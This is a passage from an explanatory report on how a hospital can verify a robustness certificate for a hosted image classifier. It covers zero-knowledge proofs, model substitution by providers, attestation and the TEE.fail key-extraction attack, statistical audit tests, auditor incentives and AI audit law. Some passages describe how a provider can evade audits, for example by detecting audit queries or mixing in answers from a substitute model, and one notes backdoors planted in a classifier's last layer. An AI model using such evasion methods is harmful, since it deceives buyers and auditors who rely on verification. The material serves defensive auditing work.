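Without the check on the remainder, for example, the provider could claim that 17 divided by 5 is 1,000, because the equation $17 = 5 \times 1{,}000 - 4{,}983$ is true. A false result like this in the middle of the calculation could turn a negative margin into a positive one.

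Such errors have done damage in deployed zero-knowledge systems. Xue and colleagues cite missing constraints that let attackers forge transactions. They point out that these attacks are hard to detect because the person checking sees only the proof, which is valid.

Developers have a strong incentive to remove checks, because more checks make proving slower. In PANDA, the checks that numbers lie in the right range or table took about 62% of the proving time on one network with 1,024 units per hidden layer. Xue and colleagues found that up to 48.7% of the constraints were redundant in circuits from ezkl and zkml, two widely used frameworks for machine learning. Their tool removed 25.5% on average, which made proving 33.4% faster.

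Removing redundant checks safely is difficult. Suppose a circuit requires that $x + y = 10$ and that $x$ and $y$ are each between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because it follows from the sum and the other range check. But if a developer removes both, the circuit accepts $x = 1{,}000$ and $y = -990$. The tool by Xue and colleagues removes a check only if it can derive the same fact from the remaining checks.

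The study did not cover PANDA, which has its own specially written proof system. Nobody seems to have reported a missing constraint in PANDA, but it is also new. The hospital's auditor can reduce the risk in several ways:

- The auditor should generate the circuit from the public architecture and run the checking program itself. A provider that supplies either one has in effect chosen its own examiner.
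- Both programs should be public, so that other specialists can look for errors.
- The auditor can build a small fragile model of its own, alter the record of its CROWN run, and see whether the system accepts a false claim.

Passing the last test is weak evidence, because the auditor may not think of the alteration that works.

### Showing the weights to an auditor

The alternative is to let a trusted auditor read the weights in confidence. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) argues that this is rarely practical because the auditor gets access to trade secrets and charges a lot for the rare expertise and strong security the work requires. Often there is nobody whom both the provider and the users trust.

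Where there is such an auditor, it can check much more than a PANDA proof covers.

| | PANDA proof | Auditor with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Types of network | Fully connected; the largest tested had 2.9 million parameters | Any that a verifier or smoothing can handle |
| Norm | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ |
| Rounding on the deployment machine | Not covered | The auditor can run the model there |
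| Suspicious structures in the weights | Hidden | The auditor can look for them |
| CROWN on 300 images, largest ReLU network tested | 19 hours to prove and 48 minutes to check | About 2 minutes |
| Who can confirm the result | Anyone with the proof | Only the auditor |

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the weights secret can prevent other checks that a robustness certificate doesn't replace. They also warn that a provider could publish its certificates selectively or let buyers read too much into them.

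A zero-knowledge proof is the better choice when many buyers need to check the same small model, such as a lender's model with a few dozen inputs, and no auditor is acceptable to all of them. It is also useful if the provider operates in a country where the buyer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement, or if the weights would reveal patients' records.

For now, an auditor with access to the weights is the better choice for the hospital. The hospital's certificate uses the $\ell_2$ norm, its images probably need a more complex network than PANDA has handled, and the software that would keep the weights secret is not ready. The provider also has less reason to object to disclosure if one auditor sees the weights than if every customer does, as long as the auditor is independent of both sides.

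The two methods can also be combined. An auditor can read the weights once, look for backdoors, test the model on the deployment machine and confirm that the weights match the published commitment. When the hospital later wants to test new images, the provider can supply zero-knowledge proofs for the same commitment, so the auditor doesn't have to keep a copy of the weights.

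## Confirming that the certified model is the one in use

A published commitment fixes which model the auditor certified, but not which model answers the hospital's queries. The hospital sends each slide image to the provider's server and gets back a class. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls it model substitution when a provider advertises one model and serves another. The substitute may be a smaller model, a compressed or further trained version of the advertised one, or a model from a different family.

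A certificate applies only to the model it was computed for. A substitute that agrees with the certified model on 99% of ordinary images may still be fragile around every one of them, because comparing outputs on those images doesn't test the surrounding regions that the certificate covers. A provider also substitutes a different model if it serves the base network without the smoothing.

Cai and colleagues describe two ways to hide a substitution. The provider can send a random share of the queries to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Or it can look for queries that seem to come from an audit, such as well-known test questions, and send only those to the genuine model. The 300 images from the hospital's auditor would be easy to spot if they all arrived in one afternoon from a new account.

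### Mismatches in commercial services

The best evidence on how often providers substitute a different model concerns language models, which customers' software usually reaches through an application programming interface (API). *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often where the official service is unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested three of them in depth, with eight models each. They used a fingerprinting program that sends set questions and compares the answers with those of known models. It matched 11 of the 24 offerings to a model other than the one advertised. On two services, answers from the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

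When the researchers tested the program on services they had set up themselves, it flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. If those rates hold elsewhere, fewer than one of the 24 results should be a false alarm, but the trial covered only six set-ups.

Test scores did not reliably show whether a service had substituted another model. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the three shadow services. Yet the fingerprints at all three matched Gemini-2.5-flash, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Qwen2.5-7B, which one service seemed to be selling as GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. The difference showed only in competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

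Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match does not prove which model is running or that anyone meant to deceive. They did not contact the services, because a warning might have changed what the services did. Their study therefore lacks the operators' explanations.

Faults can also make a service differ from the model it advertises. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's tool use only 61–72% of the time. It also describes a bug that Anthropic disclosed in its own service, which for weeks prevented the model from choosing the most likely next token. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Neither case is evidence that a provider intended the difference.

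In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The score was slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

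Meta said that it often experiments with several versions of a model. It had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, but Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users took it for the public release. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was later harsher. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team used different models for different tests. LMArena's statement describes a misreading of its policy and a lack of clarity, and does not allege deception.

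Outsiders could discover the Llama mismatch because Meta had released a model they could compare. The hospital can't make such a comparison unless its provider supplies a copy of the model.

### Hashing the downloaded model

If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it can use the strongest and easiest check, which is to compare file hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same value. The auditor puts the hash of the certified files in the certificate, and the hospital checks that the files it received have the same hash.

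Like the commitment, the hash has to cover any rescaling, noise and voting as well as the weights. The hospital should also repeat the comparison each time the software starts, in case an automatic update has replaced a file. The same files can behave differently on another machine, so the hospital still needs the hardware checks.

Hashing does not help if the provider hosts the model, because the provider can copy the correct hash from the certificate and send it to the hospital while running a different model.

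### A proof with each answer

When the provider hosts the model, the hospital needs evidence tied to each answer. The provider can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the public architecture, with weights that match the commitment, produces that answer from the hospital's image. The hospital checks the proof and confirms that the commitment is the one in the certificate. A provider that used a substitute model to generate the answer can feasibly produce a valid proof only if the certified model gives the same answer. The hospital therefore receives the certified model's answer even if the provider first ran a substitute.

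Published proving times are too long for routine use with large language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At one run per token, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. Those systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster. Proofs for small models take much less time, but a smoothed answer needs a proof for every noisy copy of the input.

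Proving only a sample of the answers would take less computation. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes services that answer immediately and produce a proof later if someone selects that query for an audit. By the earlier rule of thumb, 30 successful proofs for randomly chosen past answers show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the answers differ from the certified model's. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 600 proofs. The provider also has to sign each answer when it sends it, or it could later deny having given the wrong ones.

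Gong and colleagues' main finding is that a provider can produce a valid proof without doing as much computation as the model's advertised size implies.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation lets a remote customer check which program is running there.

1. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The program in turn refuses to load any weights whose hash differs from the certified one.
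2. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed report also contains a public key for encrypting messages to the protected program.
4. The hospital checks the signature, compares the measurement with the value in the certificate, and encrypts its images with the key from the report.

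Without the last step, the provider could show a report from one machine and send the images to another. The hospital also needs to know what the measured program does, so Cai and colleagues call for open-source software and a reliable way to distribute or verify the models' hashes.

Attestation adds far less overhead than a proof. Cai and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 processor with and without protection. When 64 requests ran at once, protection reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15%.

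An auditor could use the same mechanism for the original test without needing to see the weights. It would put its test program and the model in the protected area, and the processor would sign the result together with the hashes of both. The hospital could then check that the model hash matches the one in its own reports.

Cai and colleagues point out that attestation requires the hospital to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Attestation protects the hospital less when the provider owns the machine and can open it. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that places an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory. The team used it to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. A provider with such a key could sign a report naming the certified model while running a different one, and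 the report would pass all of the hospital's checks.

Attestation is therefore more convincing if the provider rents the machine from a data centre that has no stake in the sale and does not let its customers touch the hardware. If the machine is in the provider's own building, an attestation report still makes it harder to swap the model using software alone, but it does not prove to the hospital that a determined provider hasn't swapped it.

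### Re-running past queries

If the auditor has a copy of the certified weights, it can check the service without proofs or special hardware. The hospital records its ordinary queries and the answers it receives. The auditor later picks some of these queries at random, runs the certified model on the same images, and compares the results. The provider answers before the auditor picks, so it cannot tell which queries will be checked and send only those to the certified model.

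The auditor should compare the scores as well as the classes, as when comparing machines. A substitute that returns the same class as the certified model on 99% of images will differ in class on only about three images out of 300, but its scores will usually differ noticeably on almost all 300. For a smoothed model, the provider also has to record the random seed for each query so that the auditor can recreate the noise.

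Exact comparison is difficult with language models because tiny rounding differences can change a word and everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues mention an experiment in which the same question, run 1,000 times without any deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers. Their method feeds the provider's answer back into a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have picked each token with the same random seed. For an honest provider, more than 98% of the tokens match. The method distinguished a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, and it requires no extra computation from the provider.

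Other methods require the provider to send a summary of the model's internal values with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this is not enough on its own, because a provider could produce the text in some other way, run the genuine model over it afterwards, and send a summary of the values from that run.

### Comparing the distribution of answers

An auditor with no cooperation from the provider can still compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each question from both sources and test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If $S_{PP}$ is the average similarity of two answers from the trusted copy, $S_{QQ}$ that of two answers from the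 service, and $S_{PQ}$ that of one answer from each, the distance is

$$D = S_{PP} + S_{QQ} - 2S_{PQ}.$$

Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%, and that both answer "no" the rest of the time. Two answers from the copy agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$. It would be zero if the two sources were identical. Real samples vary by chance, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original ones.

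With 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test detected swaps between models from different families 100% of the time, but the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial offerings of Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

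Mixing defeats this test fairly easily. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of its 8-bit version, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time even without mixing. Two simpler methods were no better at detecting compression. Text classifiers distinguished compressed models from the originals about as well as chance, and asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer.

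Honest services may also differ from one another in their settings for randomness, in whether they discourage repeated words, and in any hidden instructions they add to each query. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two earlier tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a service that used a different model for 10% of its answers.

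*API-TAIL* proposes a method that looks for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. It calculates how unlikely each answer would be from a trusted copy of the advertised model, compared with what that copy normally produces. It then adjusts one setting, the temperature, to make the whole batch look as typical as possible. This removes most of the differences that an honest provider's answers would also show, because those differences affect every answer. Finally, it counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too unlikely, and flags the batch if there are more than honest variation would explain.

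On 26 services believed to be honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. However, the results depend heavily on the substitute. With answers of up to 400 tokens, the method detected an older Qwen model of the same size 69% of the time when one company served it and 0% when the model's developer did. Doubling the number of requests did not improve the 0% rate. The company that developed the method also ran these tests, using simulated mixtures, so an independent trial would be useful.

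All of these tests fail if the provider recognises the audit, so the auditor should use questions that resemble ordinary ones and spread them over time and across customer accounts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that auditors often have less control than this, because outsiders may have to work from past answers without choosing the questions or the settings. Some APIs report the probability of each token, which gives a much stronger signal, but Cai and colleagues note that a provider can withhold these probabilities or return genuine ones only when it suspects an audit.

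Statistical tests are a last resort for the hospital because they compare long strings of text, while an image classifier returns one class per image and may have no randomness to compare. Without a trusted copy of the model, the hospital can only watch for sudden changes in accuracy or in the share of images on which the model abstains. Such monitoring might reveal a crude substitute, but not one that is merely less robust.

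### Updates and new certificates

An honest provider will also want to update the certified model from time to time, to fix a fault or train it on newer slides. Strictly, any change to the weights, the rescaling, the noise or the voting rule invalidates the old certificate.

The effects of further training are hard to confine to one task. Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code, then tested its continuations of Wikipedia passages. Their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. An update meant to improve the hospital's model on one rare stain could weaken it on common ones.

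A certificate can survive a sufficiently small change if someone can bound its effect. The toy network from the start has the margin $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which stays above 0.4 when both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If an update moves each of the two weights by at most $\delta$, the lower bound becomes

$$0.8(2 - \delta) - 1.2(1 + \delta) = 0.4 - 2\delta,$$

so the certificate still holds for any $\delta$ below 0.2. In a deep network, the possible effect of a change can grow from layer to layer, and the permitted change may be too small to be useful.

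A hash changes just as completely after a tiny correction as after a full replacement, so it cannot show how large a change was. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that an update stayed within an agreed limit. The limit can apply to the number of weights that changed, the overall size of the change (its $\ell_2$ norm), or the rank of the change, which is the number of patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, needed to add up to it. LoRA, a common retraining method that needs relatively little computing power, produces low-rank changes.

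The proof for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters was 1.7 MB. It took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The prototype only simulated part of the cryptography, so these times are provisional.

The limit on overall size also needs correcting before anyone relies on it. The method multiplies the change by 40 random lists of plus and minus ones and rejects the update if any total is too large. With the published settings, the threshold is about 4.4 times the permitted size. By a normal approximation, if a change is 1.5 times the permitted size, at least one of the 40 totals would exceed the threshold about 13% of the time. Yet Shang and colleagues report rejecting 498 out of 500 such changes. Their security proof also uses an upper limit on a probability as if it were a lower limit.

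Even a correct proof of this kind limits only changes to the weights, not changes to the model's behaviour, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. The backdoors that Eggen and colleagues planted changed only the last layer of a classifier. That layer's weights form a table with one row per class, so in a model with eight classes or fewer, no change to the table can have a rank above eight. A provider could replace the whole last layer of such a model and still prove that it had stayed within a rank limit of eight.

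The hospital can use such a proof to hold the provider to a promised type of update, but it should still have the auditor certify the new version on fresh images. Until the auditor has finished, the provider can keep serving the old version, whose commitment still matches the certificate. If the old version has a fault too serious to tolerate until then, the hospital can send the affected slides to a pathologist.

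## Independent auditors, contracts and legal penalties

The technical checks rely on people to draw the fresh images, read the secret weights and report the failures along with the passes. So far the hospital's auditor has done all this honestly. But if the provider chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again next year, the auditor can earn more by being lenient. It could pick easy images, or run the test three times and report only the best result.

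### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about this temptation comes from environmental regulation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and send the regulator an annual report.

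Factories shopped around for cheap and friendly auditors, even though the system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing their measurements.

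The sample consisted of 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, set in advance.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within about two weeks.
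- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's figures matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but only 41% were within it according to the repeat measurements. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

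Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate figures still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

The improvement came from firms changing how they reported, not from hiring more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system than at one under the old.

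Pollution also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Part of this figure comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator responded to violations. Among the cases it acted on, it ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the power, in more than 70% of those where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those just above it.

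The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered, because the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, while those reported under the old system did not. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

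### What carries over to model audits

A model auditor under the old Gujarat arrangements would face the same temptation, but its work would be easier to check. A committed model stays fixed, so if the first auditor keeps the images and the random seed, a second auditor can repeat the calculation on the same kind of machine and should get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. Pollution varies from day to day, so a pollution auditor whose figure differs from a later one can blame the weather or the production schedule.

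Suppose a dishonest auditor invents 30 of its 300 results, and a second auditor repeats 60 of the 300, chosen at random. The chance that the second auditor repeats none of the invented results is less than 1 in 1,000. But repeating the calculations does not show that the images were a fair sample, so the second auditor should also draw a few dozen new images.

A regulator or a group of hospitals could also look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If the pass mark is 90% and an auditor's reports show many models at 90% or 91% and almost none at 88% or 89%, somebody has probably been adjusting the results. This check requires a collection of reports that includes failed models, which a single buyer will not have.

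Re-checks deter an auditor only if being caught costs enough. Suppose a lenient report would bring in $50,000 of future business, and there is a 20% chance that a re-check will expose it. On average, leniency pays unless exposure costs the auditor more than $250,000. Losing the right to do audits might cost a busy firm that much, but a warning letter would not.

Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms to choose from each year, while *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* describes the expertise needed to audit a model as rare and expensive. The Gujarat regulator could shut down a factory, whereas a hospital can only refuse to buy. A provider that dislikes the new arrangement can also decline to seek a certificate. Even in Gujarat, where the penalty for not filing was closure, each year about 30% of factories under the new system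 filed no report.

Duflo and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other sectors, and suggest that auditors stay with a client for longer than a year when the client's business takes time to learn. A longer term may make sense for auditing a model with complicated software around it.

### Whether the provider should pay

There are good reasons to let the provider pay for a robustness audit. One audit can serve every hospital that buys the model, and if hospitals had to pay, each would be tempted to wait for another to pay first. A small hospital may be unable to afford an audit. The provider also has to cooperate whoever pays, since it holds the weights.

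A reputation for accuracy can also restrain an auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with such a reputation charged more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors. But they point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight. They cite a study of two credit agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

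Having the buyer pay does not remove the conflict of interest. A hospital that regrets its purchase may prefer an auditor who finds fault.

A reasonable compromise is for the provider to pay a fixed fee before the audit starts and for someone else to choose the auditor. A group of hospitals could keep a list of qualified firms and draw one at random. The fee has to cover the cost of a proper test, or the auditor will have a reason to skip part of it. The experiment changed both who chose the auditor and where the money came from, so it can't show which matters more.

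### What access an auditor needs

An auditor that can only send images to the provider's server can measure accuracy and count votes, but it cannot run a verifier on the weights or look for a signature check hidden in the network. For those checks, it needs the final model file, time on the machine that will run the model, and the software that rescales images, adds noise and counts votes.

The auditor also needs records of when the provider first obtained the test images and of the results of every earlier certification run, because testing the model cannot supply this information. It should also ask whether any other auditor has examined the same model, since a provider could hire several firms and publish only the report in which the model passes.

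Providers worry that an auditor will leak the weights or work for a competitor. One answer is for the auditor to work on the provider's premises, using its own computer and wiping the storage before leaving. If the audit ran on the provider's computer, the provider could alter what the verifier reads or reports, though this arrangement would be more convenient. A confidentiality agreement should cover the weights, the training data and patients' records, but not the result, so that the provider can't hide a failed audit.

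### Robustness in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to regulating what a robustness certificate covers. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. But the article sets no norm, radius or pass mark, and it does not require a proof, so an attack report might be enough.

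Article 15 also treats the provider as the defender, because the attackers it describes are unauthorised third parties. Other articles are more useful against a dishonest provider. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, so the hospital gets a written claim that it can check. Article 99 sets fines, which go to the state rather than the buyer. A company that gives misleading information to a regulator or an official assessor in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, and one that breaks the main duties on high-risk systems faces up to €15 million or 3%.

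Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who carries it out depends on the type of system:

- For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions on hiring and personal credit, the provider assesses itself. The loan model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example would fall into this group if it judged individuals' creditworthiness.
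- For biometric systems such as facial recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.
- Products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, keep that assessment, which then also covers the AI requirements.

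The hospital's classifier probably belongs in the last group, because EU law requires a notified body to assess software for diagnosing cancer from tissue samples. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors, although national authorities supervise these bodies.

A notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests can run its own. It can demand the trained model, including its parameters, only if that is necessary and it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check compliance. It may therefore approve a model without having examined the parameters.

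These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so the hospital should check the current text before relying on them.

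### Standards for assessing neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods and groups them into statistical, formal and empirical methods. These correspond roughly to statistical certificates, mathematical proofs and attack reports. The second part, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods, such as using solvers or propagating bounds through a network.

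The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives a hospital and its provider a common vocabulary, and an auditor could cite the second part to justify their procedure. The series describes methods but doesn't set a minimum radius or certified accuracy, so the buyer has to decide what is good enough. A certificate marked "assessed according to ISO/IEC 24029" still has to state the norm, the radius, the inputs and the result.

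Following the series is also not enough to establish compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal.

### Auditor laws in California and Illinois

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first creates a public register. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its independence, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job with the provider in the previous 12 months. People can report misconduct on the register's website, and violators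 can be removed from the register and referred to the state's attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

The audit report would help a buyer because the auditor has to describe what it did not assess and any material gaps in its access or evidence. If the hospital's auditor never saw the weights, it would have to disclose that in the report. The auditor must also keep its supporting documents for at least ten years.

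But the law may not apply to the hospital. It covers only audits that assess the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with California law. A private test of whether a model is robust at radius 0.5 isn't covered unless some state law makes it necessary. The law also requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, not to that company's customers, so the hospital would have to get a copy by contract.

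The second law, SB 813, lets a state agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. Providers may pay these auditors at market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Nobody has to use these auditors, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

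An early draft of the law, from March 2025, would have granted civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025). A provider that obtained a certificate by cheating could then have used it to defeat its victims' claims. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

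Both laws let the provider choose its auditor. The ban on paying for results removes the most obvious incentive for leniency, but an auditor can still hope that a lenient report will bring more work. Registration, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal are similar to the safeguards Gujarat had when its system failed. Neither law requires random assignment of auditors or routine re-checks, though the agency can adopt further professional standards for registered auditors.

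Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory, but only for the largest developers. SB 315 covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send the report to the state. The penalty for failing to have the audit done is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that.

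The audit covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, and does not certify local robustness. The hospital's classifier is also far too small to be covered. If the provider trains on a million images 100 times each, at 3 billion operations per image each time, training takes $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The threshold is about 300 million times higher.

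Even for those developers, a federal audit could eventually replace the Illinois one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process for the state to accept compliance with federal rules that are at least equivalent to its own.

| Rule or standard | Does it apply to the hospital's classifier? | What it requires or offers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if sold in the EU | An appropriate level of robustness, with no set radius | 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
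| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Methods for assessing robustness | Published in 2021 and 2023 |
| California AB 1405 | Only if the audit checks controls needed to comply with state law | Registered, independent auditors | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Auditors designated by the state | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, only the largest developers | A yearly audit of compliance and internal controls | 1 January 2028 |

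### IntelliVision and the system that couldn't be fooled

A provider can also break ordinary consumer protection law by claiming more than its evidence supports. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action on this basis against IntelliVision, a company whose facial recognition software is used in products such as home security systems. According to Ensor (2024), in *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?*, the company advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, no gender or racial bias, and training on millions of images from around the world. It also told potential customers that photos and videos could not fool its anti-spoofing technology, which is meant to stop someone from using a picture of an authorised person.

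The FTC compared the accuracy claim with public test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which IntelliVision had submitted its program. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* reports that the program was not among the 100 best in December 2023. The training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and the company had used software to create variants of those images. This inflates the count in the same way as treating 300 patches from ten patients' slides as 300 independent tests.

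The FTC alleged that IntelliVision did not have adequate evidence for its claim about spoofing. Faegre Drinker describes the allegation as a lack of testing. The company had to have evidence for its claim, so the FTC's case did not depend on finding a photo that fooled the software. This approach matters for robustness claims because counterexamples can be hard to find even when many exist.

The FTC announced a proposed settlement with IntelliVision in December 2024 and issued its final order in January 2025. The order prohibits the company from misrepresenting the accuracy or efficacy of its software. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision* also lists bans on misrepresenting how well the software works for different groups of people and how well it detects spoofing. A violation can cost up to $51,744. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition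 Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) adds that the company may claim its software is unbiased only if it can show "competent and reliable testing".

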